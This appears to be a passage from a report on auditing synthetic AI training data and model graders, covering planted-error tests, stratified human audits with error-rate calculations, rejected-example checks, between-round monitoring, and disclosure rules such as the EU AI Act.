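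A good test also shows what kind of error the grader misses. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) planted five errors, one of each type, in each of 30 Korean texts and programs. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test for citation checkers, stores the results of six smaller tests with each citation, so users can trace a miss to a particular property. Planted errors are less useful for measuring false alarms. In the Korean test, a reviewer lost marks for finding a genuine mistake that was already in the text.

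Planted errors can also be too easy to catch. *FinVerBench* (2026) altered figures in financial statements. Claude Sonnet 4 caught all of the errors when the figures were unrounded but only 79% when they were rounded. The test also changed one figure at a time, whereas real misstatements often change several figures consistently. Similarly, if a developer changes the bridge's opening date to 1928 but leaves its tenth anniversary in 1941, a grader can spot the contradiction from the text alone. A generator that produced the 1928 date itself would probably also put the anniversary in 1938, so the two dates would agree.

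The test used to evaluate graders also needs checking. In *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, Ballı (2026) had models write a true and a false answer about each of 500 Turkish passages, then asked three graders to pick the true one. One grader was right only 64% of the time, compared with 96% on an English set, because a length limit intended for the graders' short verdicts had also cut off one generator's false answers after a few words. The gap disappeared when Ballı fixed the limit. Before the fix, the gap had also appeared in a smaller sample, and a controlled experiment had seemed to confirm a different explanation.

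Reading the answers exposed this fault, which none of the statistical checks had caught. Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 items from each condition before calculating anything. Errors planted by software are easier to verify. Ballı wrote a program to change a number in each of 50 sentences but made it skip 20, and a simple comparison with the originals found all 20 unchanged sentences. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a tool that generates altered items for testing graders, lets a person accept, edit or reject each one.

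Testing a labelling method on existing problems can miss faults specific to a developer's own data. *X-Coder* first tested its voting method on 500 existing programming problems, where it mislabelled 5.27% of the test outputs. When people examined 150 of the synthetic tasks, 12.7% had wrong outputs. The percentages aren't directly comparable, because one counts outputs and the other counts tasks. But nearly all of the wrong outputs in the synthetic set came from tasks that didn't specify an input and output format, and a collection of verified problems would probably contain few such tasks.

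Labelled errors also help train graders, and checking them first can improve the graders. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) trained a model to find faulty proofs, using proposed errors in solutions known to be bad. Checking each proposed error before training raised the share of faulty proofs the model caught by 4.8, 2.3 and 0.6 percentage points on three test sets, though the smallest gain could be due to chance.

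### Accepted examples

Auditing a random sample of accepted examples provides an estimate of the error rate that remains after grading. This estimate includes errors the generator and grader share, as long as the auditors use evidence from neither model.

The main drawback of an audit is the human time it takes. In the audit by Xie and colleagues, inspecting a single task could take more than an hour. Their annotators first practised on a shared set of examples and agreed on more than 95% of judgments.

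Auditors should record each kind of fault separately. In the clinical data for *MeditronFO*, ambiguous questions (10 of 60 items) were more common than factual errors (6 of 60). In *Dual Optimal*, the annotator found an invalid scenario in 2.4% of accepted examples, but up to 10.8% had at least one of the audit's three kinds of fault.

### Dividing 1,000 human checks

Suppose the Aldermere training file contains 100,000 accepted examples, and the developer can afford 1,000 human checks. A simple random sample would include only about 80 of the 8,000 examples about obscure local facts. The developer therefore checks more of the hard and obscure examples, choosing at random within each group:

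| Group | Examples in file | Checked | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known facts | 80,000 | 400 | 4 | 1% |
| Calculations | 12,000 | 300 | 30 | 10% |
| Obscure facts | 8,000 | 300 | 60 | 20% |

The auditors find 94 errors in 1,000 checks, but the file's error rate isn't 9.4%, because hard and obscure examples are much more common in the sample than in the file. To correct for this, the developer multiplies each group's error rate by its share of the file:

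0.80 × 1% + 0.12 × 10% + 0.08 × 20% = 3.6%

With W for a group's share of the file, p for its error rate and n for the number checked, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(Σ W²p(1 − p)/n)

This gives a margin of error of about plus or minus 1.0 point, compared with 1.2 points for a simple random sample of the same size. The margin for obscure facts falls more, from 8.8 points to 4.5. The auditors also find 94 errors to learn from instead of about 36. By these figures, obscure facts make up 8% of the file but 44% of its errors, so they are the best place to add source-grounded grading.

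Published audits can need the same correction. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reports a human check of 300 claims, half labeled "supported" and half "unsupported". Where the two annotators agreed with each other, they confirmed 97% of the "supported" labels and 65% of the "unsupported" ones. Those figures average 81%, but if 90% of all labels were "supported", about 94% would be right.

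### Rejected examples

Checking rejected examples shows how much good data the filter discards. For *VisionFoundry* (2026), which generates images and questions to train models in visual perception, auditors examined 140 randomly chosen candidates. The filter had accepted 100, of which 99 were correct, and rejected 40, of which 10 were correct. The filter therefore accepted 91% of the correct candidates and 3.2% of the wrong ones. Because the sample included only 31 wrong candidates, one of which was accepted, the true acceptance rate for wrong candidates could be as high as 17%.

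A check may discard rare content that the data needs. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), people reviewed 1,488 pairs of synthetic images that a classifier had flagged, giving priority to rare kinds of object, and accepted 62.7% of the pairs. According to *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation* (2026), rejection is usually final in common data-generation tools, so such losses can easily go unnoticed.

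An audit of rejected examples also needs reliable labels. *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation* (2026) tested whether a filter for human-pose data removed some poses more than others. Noisy pose labels undermined the first comparison, but other measurements still suggested that the filter was selective.

### The student's answers

Testing the student model shows whether it has learned the errors in its training file. The developer prepares a fixed list of questions with verified answers, keeps them out of the training data, and asks the model the questions before and after training. Kaplan and colleagues used this method to measure damage to the model's knowledge of familiar facts, and Keisha and colleagues used 500 questions to track accuracy over about 14 rounds.

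A useful list would include facts covered by the training file, rare facts the student already knows, and unrelated facts. The developer should ask for each fact in several ways, because students can repeat a false claim in its original wording but not in a paraphrase. The developer should also sample several answers, because a single one can miss an occasional error. Software can easily compare short answers. However, the test misses errors about facts not on the list, and it doesn't identify the training examples that caused a wrong answer.

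A test can't show much improvement if the model already scores near the maximum. Myakala and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on a collection that was 70% synthetic text, with eight invented facts in the rest. The model recalled eight or seven of the facts, depending on the type of synthetic text, so removing that text could hardly raise its score. After they removed 75% of the collection, the model recalled only six or five, because they had begun to delete the documents that stated the facts.

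### Between rounds

Before a student becomes the next generator or grader, the developer can repeat the earlier tests and stop if the results have worsened. *The Kitchen Loop* (2026), which describes a system that repeatedly revises its own software, reran tests with planted errors. At first, the checks caught only a third of one group of errors, which included outdated information. By iteration 163, after the developers had added more checks, the checks caught the whole group. But developers may tune the checks to the planted items if these never change. *The Kitchen Loop* added a new group, which mixed true and false claims, at around iteration 100.

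Using the same grader in every round makes the scores easier to compare. A developer can keep a frozen copy for measurement and still update the grader that filters training data. R-Quest and J-Zero both did better with updated filters. A company can change a hosted model without changing its name, so the frozen copy should be one the developer stores. Myakala and colleagues excluded hosted models from their detector for this reason. Even a frozen grader needs new human labels each round, because its error rates can change when the generator does.

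Keeping human data in the training file protects variety but doesn't remove false examples. A separate portion kept out of training can be used for tests and as a reference for detectors.

### Records for each example

If every example has a record of its source version, generator, grader, prompts, verdict and round, a developer who finds one fault can look for others with the same cause. Behnam and colleagues recorded each stage's decision on every chat item, so a reader who rejects one decision can find other items that stage handled the same way. *HALLMARK* hides web addresses from the citation checkers it tests, but one script skipped that step. The stored results showed that this affected at most 7 of 1,119 entries in any main result.

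Recording how a decision was made doesn't ensure that the decision is right. Behnam and colleagues had a model decide where the information needed for a reply was located and write down its reason. They estimate that close to a fifth of these reasons were wrong, though only 7 of the 1,533 reference replies failed a separate check.

### The six checks compared

| Check | Example of use | Catches | Misses | Main cost |
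|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, sources, stored answers | *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* | Wrong answer keys, changed or synthetic sources | Errors the generator adds later | Searches and expert time |
| Grader on known errors | *HALLMARK* | Types of error the grader tends to accept | Types of error not in the test | Writing and verifying the cases |
| Accepted examples | Xie and colleagues | Errors that passed the filter, including shared ones | Most one-off errors, correct data that was lost | Up to an hour or more per example |
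| Rejected examples | *VisionFoundry* | Correct and rare data that was lost | Errors in the training file | Human time |
| Student on fixed facts | Keisha and colleagues | Errors learned, facts forgotten | Facts not on the list, causes of errors | Writing the list, then little |
| Between rounds | *The Kitchen Loop* | Gradual decline in the grader or student | Errors missing from every repeated test | Repeating the tests, new labels |

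### Audits that led to changes

The *X-Coder* audit led directly to a new rule that rejects tasks with a missing format. Two benchmark audits give more detail on how to trace and repair faults.

In *Delegation Intelligence in Deep Search*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of research questions from real documents. GPT-5.2 wrote the questions and answers, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote misleading documents for them, and a group of models filtered the results. Three graduate students then checked 100 accepted items, with a quota for each question type, without seeing the models' explanations of why the items were sound. By majority vote, they judged 94 usable (95% interval, 87% to 98%).

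Yao and colleagues traced each kind of fault to a stage of the pipeline. Unanswerable questions and questions that gave away their answers came from the question-writing stage, weak misleading documents came from the stage that wrote them, and the filter had missed mislabeled documents. They removed the faulty items from the current version but left the filter unchanged, and they plan to use these findings in later versions.

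They calculated the 6% fault rate before removing any items and warn that it doesn't describe the released benchmark, whose rate would have to be estimated from a new sample. Removing the faulty items cleaned up the audited sample, but the roughly 300 unchecked items probably still have a fault rate of around 6%.

Behnam and colleagues audited the chat items in *RealCompanion* with a model that had played no part in building them. The model's first instructions misdescribed the correct replies to messages that opened a conversation, and gave no guidance on some groups of messages from the companion. Correcting the instructions reduced the number of items with major findings from 952 to 633, but the number flagged for a possible fault in the content fell only from 459 to 443.

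People then read samples of the flagged items and confirmed faults in half to three quarters of them, depending on the type of item. They also read 119 unflagged items and found no faults in the replies or the messages cited. If those confirmation rates hold for all 443 flagged items, more than 200 were faulty. The 1,087 unflagged items probably contain no more than about 27 faults. The model was useful for deciding what people should read, but removing everything it flagged would have discarded many good items.

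The team replaced 19 reference replies, removed unsupported statements from another 129, rebuilt 30 items and withdrew 67. They also added automatic checks for some of the faults, such as totals that no longer matched the data, and now run these checks every time they build the dataset.

### Mistakes by human auditors

People make mistakes too, which is one objection to relying on them. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked specialists to check AI-written research reports in their own fields. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers, and four fifths of these tests contained planted errors modelled on real failures. The specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden tests correctly, so they missed at least about a quarter of the planted errors.

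The specialists did better when they had evidence to assess. An AI agent checked the claims and submitted evidence whenever it disagreed with the current label, and the specialists decided which case was stronger. After four rounds with increasingly capable agents, accuracy on the hidden claims reached 90.9%. But this procedure can't correct a wrong label if the agent agrees with it.

Experts also disagree. In *NewsBench* (2026), their agreement on the accuracy of claims in news answers was only 0.39, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Senior fact-checkers reviewed over 200 claims that experts had passed and an AI grader had flagged. In 60% of cases, the grader was right or the claim was ambiguous. One answer stated that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained.

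These results are a reason to measure the auditors' error rates and correct for them, using the same formula as for an imperfect grader. Suppose the Aldermere auditors catch 80% of the errors in hidden tests and wrongly flag 1% of the correct examples. The observed error rate of 3.6% then becomes (3.6 − 1)/(80 − 1), or 3.3%. If they wrongly flagged 2% of correct examples, the corrected rate would be only 2.1%. When errors are rare, even a few false alarms can change the estimate substantially, so the hidden tests need plenty of correct examples as well as planted errors.

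### Rare errors

A second objection is that the samples people check are too small to find rare errors. This is true of individual mistakes. If a particular kind of error affects one example in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of including one. Reviewers who find no errors in a sample can estimate an upper limit on the overall error rate, but they can't rule out a particular false date elsewhere in the data.

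However, a false fact that appears in many examples is more likely to influence the student, and an audit is also more likely to find it. If 1% of the examples give the wrong date for the bridge, a random sample of 1,000 will almost certainly include several. Once a checker finds one, software can search the whole file for the same date. Huang and colleagues also had their specialists spend more time on important and risky claims. For rare errors with serious consequences, such as a wrong drug dose, it may be better to check every example of that type than to rely on a sample.

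### Disclosure and rules

Developers' reports from 2026 vary widely in how much they disclose. The LLM-jp-4 report gives the number of responses that its filters kept, and NVIDIA's report on Nemotron 3 Ultra gives the share of translated safety examples that one filter removed, but neither figure is an error rate. *MeditronFO* includes the clinician's audit and the results from two models that screened 200 random rows from each training set. *X-Coder* and the paper by Xie and colleagues both report human audits of their training data.

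Existing rules require some of this information. The European Union's AI Act requires training data for AI systems it classes as high-risk to be free of errors "to the best extent possible". It also requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission's template for that summary covers synthetic data and the models that generated it. California's Assembly Bill 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to state whether they used synthetic data. None of these rules sets a maximum error rate or specifically requires people to check a sample of AI-graded examples.
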